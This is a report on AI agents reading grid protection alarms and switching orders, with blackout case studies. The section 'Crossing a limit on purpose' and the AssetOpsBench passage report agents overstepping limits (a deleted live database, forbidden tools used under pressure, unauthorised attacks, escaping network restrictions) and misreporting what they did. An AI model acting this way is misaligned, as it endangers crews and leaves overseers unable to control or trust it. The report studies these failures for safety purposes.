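Whether to re-energize straight away depends on how likely an internal fault is and on how much each mistake costs. The numbers here are invented, but their proportions are plausible. Testing the transformer takes eight hours, and each hour without it costs $10,000 because more expensive power plants have to run. If the transformer is healthy, skipping the tests saves $80,000. If it has an internal fault, re-energizing it turns a repairable winding into a burned-out transformer and adds $6 million of damage. Let p be the chance of an internal fault. Skipping the tests pays only if

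80,000 × (1 − p) > 6,000,000 × p,

which means that p must be below about 1.3%. If p is 5%, the expected saving is $76,000 and the expected extra damage is $300,000.

An agent can be right most of the time and still fall short of this. Suppose 30 out of 100 trips like this one are internal faults and the other 70 are nuisance trips. If the agent correctly labels 95% of the nuisance trips and 90% of the faults, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. It will label about 66.5 nuisance trips and 3 internal faults as "nuisance", so a trip with that label has a 4.3% chance (3 out of 69.5) of being an internal fault. That is more than three times the break-even point of 1.3%. To get below 1.3%, the agent would have to mislabel fewer than about 3% of the faults.

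The physical evidence is more informative in this example. Suppose the waveform record shows clear saturation in 80% of nuisance trips but only 5% of internal faults. If an engineer sees saturation, 56 nuisance trips and 1.5 faults remain out of the original 100, and the chance of a fault is 2.6%. Suppose also that the gas relay does not operate in 98% of nuisance trips and in 20% of internal faults. If it has not operated here, the chance falls to about 0.5%, which is below the break-even point, without anyone having to wait for the laboratory. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is only roughly true. A useful agent would therefore fetch the waveform record and ask somebody to check the gas relay, rather than offer a verdict from the alarm text.

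The result depends on the cost of waiting. If the trip had blacked out a town and each hour cost $100,000, the break-even point would rise to almost 12%, and the agent's 4.3% would be low enough to justify re-energizing the transformer on financial grounds alone. The calculation also leaves out the risk to anyone near the transformer when it is re-energized, so an operator who decided to take the chance would at least want to clear the site first.

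### Tests on documents and alarm text

In most published tests, language models read text, and the results are fairly good. In 2024, McGuinness, an engineer at EPRI Europe, tested four commercial models as aids for protection engineers, using their ordinary web chat. He did not name the models because the products were changing so quickly. All four extracted the relevant protection details from a 22-page specification for a fictional substation. They also extracted the correct currents and voltages from short-circuit simulation printouts, although one identified a fault partway along a line as a fault at the substation.

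Drawings were harder for the four models, and none could consistently identify how a substation's busbars were arranged. For example, McGuinness reports that models mistook a breaker-and-a-half layout for a double busbar. Two models matched lines to the right equipment data. Another returned a valid identifier for the wrong line, and gave voltage-measurement data from 110-kilovolt equipment when he had asked about a 400-kilovolt line. No model made up a value on this test. This matters for incident triage because a check for invented data would not have caught the answer about the wrong line.

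The models also had to calculate relay settings from a grid model and a short set of rules. Only two identified that a line ran alongside another circuit and therefore needed different settings. In mid-2024 only one model could analyse the grid files properly, but by the end of the year three could. Newer models would probably do better. McGuinness reports how many models passed each test rather than how often each model was wrong, so his results can't be turned into an error rate.

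EPRI and RMIT built something closer to an alarm assistant for the Australian project. Kelly describes a prototype in which Meta's Llama 3 turns a question into a database query, runs it on a set of alarms and puts the result into plain English. It correctly listed the devices and substations in the data and answered a question about one device. The alarms were synthetic because security rules barred the use of AEMO's real data with language models, and the developers had set up the prototype to match questions to queries they had already designed. Kelly warns that free-form questions wouldn't get accurate answers. Operators are likely to ask such questions during an incident.

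In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, as "normal" or "critical". It was right about 98% of the time on two public datasets, roughly as good as conventional classifiers that the researchers had trained for the task. The critical messages came from periods of attack or other dangerous behaviour on the network, so the study tested GPT-4o's ability to spot suspicious traffic, not its ability to work out what a relay had done.

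AEMO's system recorded 8.8 million alarm entries in two months, or about 144,000 a day. Even with 98% accuracy, an agent that sorted all of them would get nearly 2,900 wrong every day. Most of those entries are routine notices from computers and communication links, and existing filters hide many of them from operators, so the real number of mistakes would be much smaller. It would still matter most which entries the agent got wrong.

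### Tests on diagnosing events

Fewer researchers have tested whether language models can work out what happened on a grid. Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026), in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, gave three models a description of a simulated network, its measurements and a written account of an incident. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial ones. They had to classify the event, find what had changed in the network, locate bottlenecks, check N-1 security and estimate congestion. Their average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 out of 1. These averages combine all five tasks, so a utility can't use them to work out how often a model would misclassify an event.

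To find out what the models based their answers on, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much the scores fell. Removing the network description lowered the scores by about 0.55 points and removing the measurements lowered them by about 0.46, so the models did mostly use engineering evidence. But in some versions the written account offered a shortcut to the answer, and that text raised the scores slightly even though the models should have given it no weight. This is a concern for triage because if the first operator on the scene has typed "looks like another nuisance trip" into the log, an agent may repeat that judgment as if it had confirmed it independently.

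Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair 89 failures involving misleading or shortcut text by having the models answer again with restrictions on which evidence they could use. In the 75 cases that gave a valid comparison, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.89. This suggests many of the mistakes came from how the models used their input rather than from a lack of knowledge. The study was a proof of concept with 50 basic scenarios, and someone had to specify beforehand what evidence each task required.

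Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on relay data closest to the transformer example, in *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*. They wrote out as text the currents on both sides of a transformer during the 20 milliseconds around a differential trip, and trained small language models to tell real faults from falsified measurements. The best model, DistilBERT, caught 97.6% of the falsified cases without misclassifying any real faults. Among conventional methods, one neural network caught 97.0% and a random forest 95.7%, so the language model added little accuracy.

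This result doesn't apply to nuisance trips. The falsified data came from simulated attacks, and the categories didn't include saturation or any other non-malicious cause of a false trip. The test cases were also very similar to the training cases, since all of them came from one simulated system, with generators running between 350 and 360 megawatts and every event starting within the same 20 milliseconds. DistilBERT is a small classifier, and its score doesn't show whether a general-purpose agent could interpret the same currents.

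Tests of other kinds of machine-learning models suggest that their accuracy depends heavily on the grid. *EvEMTBench* (2026) tests models that read relay waveforms. On two simulated grids of the same kinds they had trained on, the selected models missed about 19 to 26% of the short stretches of data that contained a fault. On unfamiliar kinds of grid, they did about as well as chance, mostly because they labelled nearly everything as a fault. These aren't language models, which might generalise differently, but a good score on one utility's network is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another's.

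Researchers use simulations mainly because few real protection records are public, detailed enough and reliably labelled, according to *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026). The paper's own case study uses 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt network. Its basic version leaves out imperfect measuring transformers, missing data and communication problems, which are among the main things that make a nuisance trip hard to recognise.

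AEMO's incident-matching software is one of the few tools tested on real control-room alarms, but it uses a small neural network rather than a language model. Its developers trained it on 3,271 labelled alarms and tested it on 82, and it correctly classified whether an alarm belonged to an incident about 93% of the time. Sixty-six of the 82 test alarms didn't belong to an incident, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%. Kelly cautions that the sample was small, and AEMO hadn't put the tool into real-time use.

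No published study appears to measure how often language models misread protection alarms in a working control room. Field data also seem to be missing on how often agents mistake internal faults for nuisance trips and how often operators act on such a mistake. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) described the broader question of how language models perform on large amounts of numerical grid data as largely unexplored. Their own evaluation used a simulated network with 14 connection points. Utilities that run pilots may have better data, but until they release it, claims that an agent reads alarms safely rest on tests that don't measure how it reads them in a working control room.

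### The Chilean blackout of February 2025

The blackout that hit Chile on 25 February 2025 shows how much can depend on reading a protection message correctly, though no AI was involved. In *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the country's grid coordinator reports that both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line tripped at 15:15 while carrying about 1,800 megawatts. There was no fault on the line. The flow shifted to weaker 220-kilovolt lines, which also tripped, and the grid split in two. The southern part collapsed within seconds and the northern part about four minutes later, cutting off Chile's entire demand of 11,066 megawatts.

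The line's differential protection caused the trip. It works like the transformer version, except that the two relays are at opposite ends of a line and have to exchange measurements over a communication channel. In one of the line's two sets of relays, the main communication module had failed and the differential function was inactive. According to the line's owner, Interchile, that function operated unexpectedly during an attempt to recover the channel and resynchronise the relays. Interchile told the coordinator that it still didn't know exactly why and was investigating.

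*Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a later presentation by one of the coordinator's managers (Velar, 2025), attributes the trip more directly to a manual intervention to resynchronise the protection's communication module. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, a conference paper by coordinator staff (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the trip followed the reconnection of the channel.

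The coordinator had known about the failed module for almost two hours when the outage began. AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025) quotes from the coordinator's letter to the Chilean regulator. At 13:35, Interchile had reported that the main module was out of order and the backup communications were fully operational. The coordinator kept running the grid normally because the protection was redundant and Interchile had not warned of a possible false trip. The coordinator also told the regulator that Interchile's staff then worked on the system without informing the dispatch centre and without a work permit.

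The 13:35 message seems to have been true, but people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. Redundant relays make it less likely that a fault goes undetected, because either set can trip the line without the other. For the same reason, they don't stop one set from tripping the line by mistake. "The backup is working" was therefore good evidence that the line had protection, but not that it was safe to restart the failed channel while the line was carrying 90% of its capacity, the loading that Velar gives.

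An agent could easily make the same inference. One failed module with a healthy backup looks like a minor communication alarm, and restarting the link looks like the obvious remedy. SEA-IT's example prompt, "Recycle the link? Y/N", lets an operator approve a similar action with a single keystroke. To recognise the danger, the agent would need to know that this link carried line protection, how the relays behave when they resynchronise, and how much the grid depended on the line at that moment.

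Blaming the whole blackout on one restart would be unfair. Velar and colleagues simulated the same line trip with every generator and emergency scheme working as Chilean rules require, and found that the grid would probably have survived.

### People misread alarms too

The operators in Ohio and the technicians in Chile were human, and engineers are responsible for many of the wrong relay settings behind misoperations. Experts also make mistakes in writing. McGuinness reports that one model inverted the factor for converting a line's impedance into the value a relay measures. He says the model should have multiplied by the voltage ratio divided by the current ratio. If each ratio is defined in the usual way, as the full-size value divided by the scaled-down one, the correct factor is the current ratio divided by the voltage ratio. He may have been using a different convention, but it is just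 as possible that the article has the factor backwards.

To be worth using, an agent only has to make fewer dangerous mistakes than the operator would make without it. None of the experiments above compares agents with unaided operators on the same set of trips. Quite possibly, an agent would already do better on a night with a thousand alarms an hour.

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Operators tend to make different mistakes, depending on their training and how tired they are, but twenty utilities using the same model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a regional storm produces a confusing pattern of alarms at twenty substations. If each has its own operator with an independent 5% chance of misreading it, the average is one mistake, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 400. If a single model reads all twenty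 and has a 5% chance of misreading that pattern, the average is still one, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that all twenty readings are wrong. N-1 security does not guarantee that the grid can withstand several bad decisions in the same hour.

Habits that come from the model or the vendor's instructions would spread this way to every utility that uses them. Examples are a tendency to call differential trips near a line fault "nuisance" or to treat an empty alarm list as good news. Errors caused by an outdated network diagram or a peculiar abbreviation would mostly stay within the utility that owns it. *EvEMTBench* offers a small warning about shared errors, because its models mostly erred in the same direction on unfamiliar grids, towards seeing faults everywhere. That is the safer direction for a locked-out transformer, but another model might not lean the same way.

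Shared errors are also easier to fix. When McGuinness pointed out the conversion error, the model avoided it for the rest of that chat, and he suggests writing such corrections into the settings guide that the model reads. A vendor could do this for every customer in an afternoon, whereas retraining every operator in a region takes months. But the vendor has to find out about the error first, so utilities would need to report misread alarms even when the mistake caused no harm. They would also need to rerun their old cases whenever the model changes, because an update can introduce a new mistake at every site on the same day.

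## Mistaking what a work order covers

An agent can read every alarm correctly and still do something that nobody authorised. Suppose a work order covers breaker 21, and the agent also opens breaker 23 because that breaker's inspection is overdue. The agent may be right about the layout, the breaker's position and the inspection date, but it has mistaken the order's scope, which is the equipment, actions, time and conditions that an instruction covers.

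Better substation data can often correct a misreading of the equipment, but it helps less with a scope error, because sensors don't measure what people agreed the work would cover. The agent that opened breaker 23 might answer every question about the substation correctly, so a test of its engineering knowledge wouldn't reveal the problem.

An agent without control access can still mistake the scope of a job and draft a switching order for the wrong breaker, which an operator may then carry out. The maintenance request itself can also be wrong. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan warn that inaccurate or incomplete requests can cause problems in real-time operations, and an agent that follows such a request to the letter will repeat the error.

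### The parts of scope

A work order might read "isolate line 2 for insulator replacement, Tuesday 09:00 to 15:00". It leaves out the breakers, the switching sequence, the state of the rest of the grid and the name of the person in charge of the crew. An experienced operator knows these things or knows whom to ask. The table divides a work order's scope into six parts and gives a hypothetical error for each.

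| Part of scope | What people agreed | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Open breaker 22 at Alder substation | Opens breaker 22 at Cedar substation | A healthy circuit at Cedar may lose its supply, and line 2 stays live |
| Operations | Switch off automatic reclosing on line 2 | Also switches reclosing back on for line 4 | A crew is working on line 4 while it is live, and after a fault the breaker would close again |
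| Order | Test line 2 for voltage, then earth it | Goes straight to earthing | If the line is still live, closing the earthing switch causes a short circuit |
| Hours | Do the work on Tuesday | Starts on Wednesday, after a storm delayed the crew | Nobody has checked whether the grid can spare line 2 on Wednesday |
| Grid conditions | Take line 2 out only while line 5 is in service | Starts on time, although line 5 tripped 20 minutes earlier | The next failure could black out a town |
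| Clearance | Restore line 2 after the person in charge of the crew hands back the clearance | Closes the breakers when the job's status changes to "complete" | Two people are still on the tower |

Breaker numbers are often unique only within a substation, so a search for "breaker 22" may return breakers at several substations. An agent that has just spent ten minutes on alarms from the Cedar substation could easily pick the one there.

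When a crew works on a live line, operators often disable reclosing so that if someone causes a fault, the breaker opens and stays open. On the screen, the disabled setting can look like something a colleague forgot to restore, which makes switching reclosing back on for line 4 look like a sensible correction.

An expired order is hard to recognise because its text is the same on Wednesday as it was on Tuesday. The approval depended on a study of Tuesday's loads and outages, and that study may be in another system. The condition about line 5 may be in an engineer's email rather than in the order.

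Closing the breakers because a job is marked "complete" is the most dangerous error in the table, because the operator can be sure that everyone is off the line only from the clearance. People fill in the status field in the maintenance database for their own reasons, such as to close the job before the end of a shift. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for industrial agents developed mainly at IBM, reports that technicians often log work orders after the event, so the records don't line up well in time with sensor data.

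### Isolating line 2

Suppose line 2 runs from Alder to Birch. Alder has the breaker-and-a-half layout, and its row consists of breaker 21, the connection to line 2, breaker 22, the connection to line 3, and breaker 23, in that order. Breakers 21 and 22 therefore both feed line 2, and breaker 22 also feeds line 3. At Birch, line 2 has only breaker 51. Each end of the line also has a disconnect switch between the line and its breakers.

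A simplified but correct switching order would be:

1. Confirm that the outage is still approved and that line 5 is in service.
2. Switch off automatic reclosing for line 2 at both ends.
3. Open breaker 51 at Birch.
4. Open breaker 21 at Alder.
5. Open breaker 22 at Alder.
6. Confirm that all three breakers are open and that line 2 carries no current.
7. Open line 2's disconnect at Alder, check its blades, then lock and tag it.
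8. Do the same with line 2's disconnect at Birch.
9. Test line 2 for voltage at both ends.
10. Close the earthing switches at both ends.
11. Issue the clearance to the person in charge of the crew.

Line 3 stays in service throughout, because breaker 23 still feeds it from Alder.

Now suppose the agent drafts this instead:

1. Confirm that the outage is still approved and that line 5 is in service.
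2. Switch off automatic reclosing for line 2 at both ends.
3. Open breaker 21 at Alder.
4. Open line 2's disconnect at Alder, check its blades, then lock and tag it.
5. Open breaker 51 at Birch.
6. Open line 2's disconnect at Birch, check its blades, then lock and tag it.
7. Test line 2 for voltage at both ends.
8. Close the earthing switches at both ends.
9. Issue the clearance to the person in charge of the crew.

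The agent has left breaker 22 closed because it also serves line 3 and the job is about line 2. It has reasoned that the disconnect will separate line 2 from breaker 22 anyway. It will, but at step 4 line 2 is still carrying load through breaker 22, and a disconnect can't interrupt load current. Opening the disconnect then draws an arc, which endangers whoever is turning the handle. If a motor drives the switch, the arc may only destroy equipment.

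If the technician somehow got through step 4 unhurt, the crew would be as safe as under the correct order. Both disconnects would be open, the line would be earthed, and breaker 22 could safely stay closed. A reviewer who checked only the final switch positions would find nothing wrong with this draft.

Another plausible draft has an extra step:

1. Carry out steps 1 to 10 of the correct order.
2. Open breaker 23 at Alder for its overdue inspection.
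3. Issue the clearance to the person in charge of the crew.

The crew on line 2 is safe, but line 3 has lost its last connection to Alder. If Alder is its only source, the customers on line 3 lose power. If the line is also supplied from its far end, they may keep power, but the grid has lost two lines when engineers approved the loss of one, and it may no longer be N-1 secure.

Planners combine two jobs in one outage to save a second trip, which is normally sensible, but somebody has to study the combined outage first. Patel and colleagues list "work order bundling" among the tasks industrial agents could help with.

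A general instruction to be cautious wouldn't prevent both errors. Telling the agent to "touch as little as possible" would rule out opening breaker 23, but it would also make the agent more likely to leave breaker 22 closed.

### The skipped step of 8 September 2011

People can also make mistakes with a correct switching order in front of them. On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped two steps, and the blackout that followed cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC (2012) investigated it together.

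Just before 14:00, protection at the North Gila substation bypassed a bank of series capacitors, which let a long line carry more power. The utility, Arizona Public Service, sent a technician to isolate the bank. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times, and the utility had a written order for this one. He and the system operator checked that they were using the same order. Before he started work, the operator read out steps 6 to 16, and the technician repeated each one and put a mark beside it.

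The technician did step 6 correctly, but he was preoccupied with finding a maintenance crew to help with the earths for a later step, and he wrote the completion time on the line for step 8. After several minutes of talking about the crew, he looked at the order again and continued from step 9.

Closing the switch in step 8 would have given the line's current a path around the capacitor bank. Without that path, current was still flowing through the disconnect when he began to crank it open in step 9, and the disconnect arced. He couldn't get the gearing to reverse, so he stayed under the arcing 500-kilovolt line and kept cranking, hoping to stretch the arc until it broke. At 15:27:39, the arcs on two of the three conductors touched, and the relays correctly tripped the line 43 milliseconds later.

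The line had been carrying 1,391 megawatts towards San Diego, and its loss began a disturbance that lasted 11 minutes. Two transformers in California's Imperial Irrigation District rose to 130% of their normal rating, just above the 127% at which their relays were set to trip. Both tripped within 40 seconds. Arizona Public Service told its neighbours that the line would be back in service within minutes, which was impossible because the voltages at the line's two ends had moved too far out of step for the breaker to close.

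FERC and NERC blame the blackout only partly on the technician. The same line had tripped that July without causing a cascade, and the grid should have withstood its loss. They conclude that the grid was not N-1 secure that afternoon because planning was poor and operators couldn't see enough of one another's systems. Forty-four minutes before the trip, the Imperial Irrigation District's software had calculated that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other beyond its trip point. The operator wasn't watching that display, and its alarms made no sound.

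An agent could make the technician's mistake for much the same reason. If it used the written log to decide where to resume, it would find a completion time beside step 8 and might well continue at step 9. Ordinary software is better suited to tracking the steps, because it can block step 9 until steps 7 and 8 have both been confirmed. The operator might also have helped by releasing one step at a time, since he would then have been waiting to hear about step 7.

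Long orders give people more chances to make mistakes. Campos, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven protocol for secure and standardized maneuver control in electrical substations*, note that people still make errors when they carry out switching and issue work permits, and that handwritten procedures can contain more than 100 actions. If a person gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about one in ten 100-step orders will contain a mistake.

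Campos and colleagues built an interface that carries out switching sequences, writes the reports and uses a neural network to look for errors in past events. They report that failures became 38.5% less frequent and that the network detected errors with 83% accuracy. The network isn't a language model. It learned from records of only 54 events, so the figures are tentative, but they suggest that automation can make switching safer when it follows a fixed sequence.

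### How well agents handle work orders

The most direct evidence about agents and work orders comes from AssetOpsBench, whose main version has 141 tasks about cooling equipment in data centres (chillers and air-handling units). For the work-order tasks, an agent writes and runs code that searches thousands of records of past jobs, alerts and failures.

Patel and colleagues break down the results for two smaller models by subject. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, solved 2 of the 36 work-order tasks, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, solved 7. On 65 tasks about sensors, failure modes and time series, they solved 52 and 50 respectively. So a model can do well on questions about equipment and badly on questions about the work done on it, and a utility that tested an agent only on equipment would miss this weakness.

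*AssetOpsBench* doesn't test whether agents exceed their mandate. A failed task usually means a wrong or incomplete answer about maintenance records, and none of the tasks involves switching high-voltage equipment. The models tested are also old. GPT-4.1, the best of the seven in the main comparison, completed 65% of all tasks, and current models would probably do better.

The kinds of mistakes may matter more to utilities than the scores. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), which uses a later version of the benchmark with 467 tasks, finds that failures cluster where agents have to count across documents, combine several sources or follow relationships between equipment that the records leave implicit. An agent planning the outage of line 2 would have to combine sources, because the approval, the grid study and the crew's status may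 be in different systems. It would also have to work out that breaker 22 also feeds line 3, which the work order doesn't mention.

Patel and colleagues also examined 881 records of agents at work. About 10% of the failures came from not asking for clarification. When the researchers let the specialised agents ask questions of the agent in charge of them, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. A utility could easily copy this improvement, but the question would have to go to a person, because a second agent reading the same work order is no better able to tell whether the crew has left the tower.

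An automated review of the same records found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. Such an overstatement is a nuisance in a data-centre report, but in the switching order for line 2 it could endanger the technician, whose safety at step 7 depends on the confirmation at step 6 that three breakers are open. Utilities should take such confirmations from the breakers' position sensors and the measured current rather than from the agent's summary.

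Better tests will need data that includes work-order or operational context. Patel and colleagues looked through a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that had any.

### Crossing a limit on purpose

In the examples so far, the agent didn't know the limit or misunderstood it. Some agents have also acted against limits that people had stated plainly.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's account still had the right to delete the data. Similarly, an agent with an operator's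 SCADA login could still send commands even if it had been instructed never to do so.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how often models break an explicit rule under pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it, one permitted and one forbidden, with a clear warning about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for instance about a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

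With no pressure, most models rarely used the forbidden tool, and OpenAI's o3 did so in about 2% of scenarios. At the highest level of pressure, the models used it in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79%. Yet when asked, the models classified the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time.

When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the descriptions and warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A developer who connects an agent to a substation might want to call a function "bypass interlock" rather than "complete restoration", though leaving the function out would be safer.

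The 46.9% doesn't estimate how often an agent would break a switching rule, because the scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems copying themselves, not utilities. The design also makes the forbidden tool the only way to finish. But a similar situation can arise in a control room without anyone designing it. For example, a hold tag might block the command to close breaker 12 while a town has no power. The permitted route has then failed for a very good reason, but managers put more and more pressure on the agent to restore power. The agent can do something dangerous only if the utility has given it a way around the tag.

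Newer models still have this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back for instructions. In some tests, it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. The press reports give no figures for how often any of this happened.

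Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off behind the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An agent that handles switching faces the same difficulty. If breaker 21 doesn't respond because of a brief communication failure, the agent should probably try again, but if someone has put the breaker in local control to work on it, the agent should stop. From the control room, both cases may look like a command that didn't go through.

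The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these attacks occurred even though the instructions explicitly said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes the model identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway because the action seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it.

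That reasoning would be especially dangerous in a substation, because a switching order permits only the operations it lists. Anyone who wants to do something else has to get a new order. An order about line 2 wouldn't include "do not open breaker 23", so the absence of that instruction doesn't give permission to open the breaker.

There are good reasons not to apply the 29.2% figure to utilities. The institute ran the exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it detected a simulation. Breaking into systems is also close to the task in a cybersecurity exercise, whereas an agent that sorts alarms has less reason to use unauthorised tools.

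Detecting a breach may also take too long. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The cascade of grid failures on 8 September 2011 took less than 15 minutes.

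No published test seems to measure how often agents go beyond a switching order. A utility could run one fairly easily in its training simulator by giving the agent ordinary jobs in which two substations share a breaker number, an approval expired yesterday, or a tag blocks a command while simulated customers are without power. The utility would count how often the agent stopped and asked, and how often it carried on.

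## When a wrong command causes physical harm

The harm from a misread alarm or a misjudged work order depends on the command that follows. Many wrong commands do no damage, but a few can kill someone in a fraction of a second. The table sorts wrong commands by physical effect.

| Wrong command | What happens | Time to react | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energize faulty or earthed equipment | A very large current flows at once | None for a person; relays usually trip in about a tenth of a second | The breaker reopens, but burns and injuries remain |
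| Open a switch that can't break the current | An arc forms and may spread | Seconds | Rarely, once the arc reaches other equipment |
| Connect two parts of the grid that are out of step | Current surges and wrenches nearby generators | None | Not if a generator's shaft cracks |
| Overload what remains | Lines heat up and sag | Usually minutes | Yes, until another line trips |
| Cut off customers | They lose power immediately | Depends on who they are | Usually, within minutes or hours |
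| Disable protection | Nothing, until the next fault | Anything from seconds to months | Completely, until the next fault |

Closing a breaker onto a line that a crew has earthed causes a short circuit. The earths carry most of the current past the workers and make it large enough for relays to trip quickly. If the crew hasn't fitted its earths yet, the relays may not protect the workers. If a worker whose body has a resistance of 1,000 ohms touches a local distribution line at 7,200 volts to earth, about 7 amperes will flow. A tenth of an ampere can stop a heart, but such a line may normally carry hundreds of amperes, so the substation relay would measure only a slight increase in load.

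Two parts of a grid are out of step when their voltages peak at different moments. Engineers express the gap as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. If both sides have the same voltage V and the angle between them is δ, the voltage across the open breaker between them is 2V sin(δ/2). That is about 17% of V at 10 degrees, V at 60 degrees and 2V at 180 degrees. Closing the breaker lets this voltage drive a current through the grid, and the current jerks nearby generators towards alignment. The strain is worst in the first few cycles, so reopening the breaker comes too late to prevent it.

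A mistaken power cut may endanger someone on a home ventilator once its battery runs out, even though a power cut is often the easiest mistake to reverse. Restoring power to a neighbourhood can also take longer than cutting it off. After several hours without power, heaters and refrigerators all start together and may draw enough current to trip the line again, so operators sometimes have to reconnect the neighbourhood in sections.

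*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in power systems and other critical fields, warns that an agent's errors can accumulate across steps and that its actions may be irreversible. In a switching sequence, for example, a wrong assumption at step 2 may have no effect until the agent closes a breaker at step 9.

### Opening one line out of three

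Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 180 megawatts. Each line is rated for 100 megawatts and carries 60. If any one trips, the other two carry 90 each, so the supply is N-1 secure.

An agent now opens one line, perhaps for an inspection that nobody scheduled. The other two rise to 90 megawatts each, which is within their limits. No customer loses power, and there may be no alarm. Then a tree falls on one of those two lines, and the last line has to carry 180 megawatts, although it is rated for 100. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so this line produces about 3.2 times as much heat as it would at its rating. The metal expands and the line sags. Within minutes it may touch something and trip, which would leave the city without power.

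The agent's command caused no immediate harm, but it removed N-1 security. With two lines in service, the city could safely lose one only if the two together were carrying no more than 100 megawatts. An operator who noticed the problem would have to reconnect the third line or get 80 megawatts from another source, for instance by starting a power plant inside the city.

People are unlikely to discover this mistake from its results. Suppose each line has two lasting trips a year, spread evenly, and the agent keeps the third line open for six hours. The chance that one of the other two trips during those hours is about 4 × 6 ÷ 8,760, or 1 in 365. A manager who judged the agent by outcomes would see hundreds of successful jobs for every failure. A trip is much more likely in a storm, when a triage agent would be busiest.

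Human operators made this kind of mistake in Germany on 4 November 2006. E.ON Netz, a grid company, had planned to switch off a 380-kilovolt double-circuit line early the next morning so that a ship could pass, but moved the job forward to the evening of the 4th. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, criticises the company for telling neighbouring operators very late and not checking that the grid would be secure at the new time.

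EPRG (2024), a Cambridge energy-policy research group, gives a timeline of the evening. At 21:30, E.ON's staff judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the switching would be safe, but later analysis showed that it wasn't. They opened the line at 21:38, and warnings of high flows arrived within three minutes. At 22:07 the neighbouring company, RWE, rang about an alarm on a line between the two networks. E.ON's staff again relied on judgment without running a simulation and connected a busbar. They expected this to reduce the current by 80 amperes, but the current increased.

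The grid soon split into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost power. According to Modern Power Systems' summary of the final investigation, nobody could have stopped the split once the lines began tripping. But almost half an hour passed between the switching and RWE's call, and E.ON could presumably still have reconnected the line in that time. A language model could easily suggest connecting a busbar for equally plausible reasons, and somebody would have to calculate the power flows to find out whether it would help.

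Even a calculation can be wrong if it relies on incorrect records. The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Blackout Traced to Loose Wiring* (2026) describes a report, adopted by the island's energy regulator, on the blackout of 31 December 2024. After four high-voltage lines tripped, power shifted to weaker lines, and about six minutes later one of these sagged into vegetation. The cross-section of its conductor was allegedly less than half the value used in the protection models, because of a record error dating from 2007. An agent that took line ratings from the same records would have overestimated how much power the line could carry. Consultants hired by the grid's operator, LUMA Energy, wrote the report, so it isn't fully independent.

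### "The existing safety layers will catch it"

Power systems had defences against human mistakes long before anyone proposed connecting an agent. Somebody in favour of giving agents control could argue as follows:

1. If a command causes a fault, relays disconnect the equipment.
2. Interlocks refuse operations that would be dangerous in the equipment's present state.
3. A local/remote switch blocks remote commands to equipment that someone is working on.
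4. Tags block commands that would endanger a crew.
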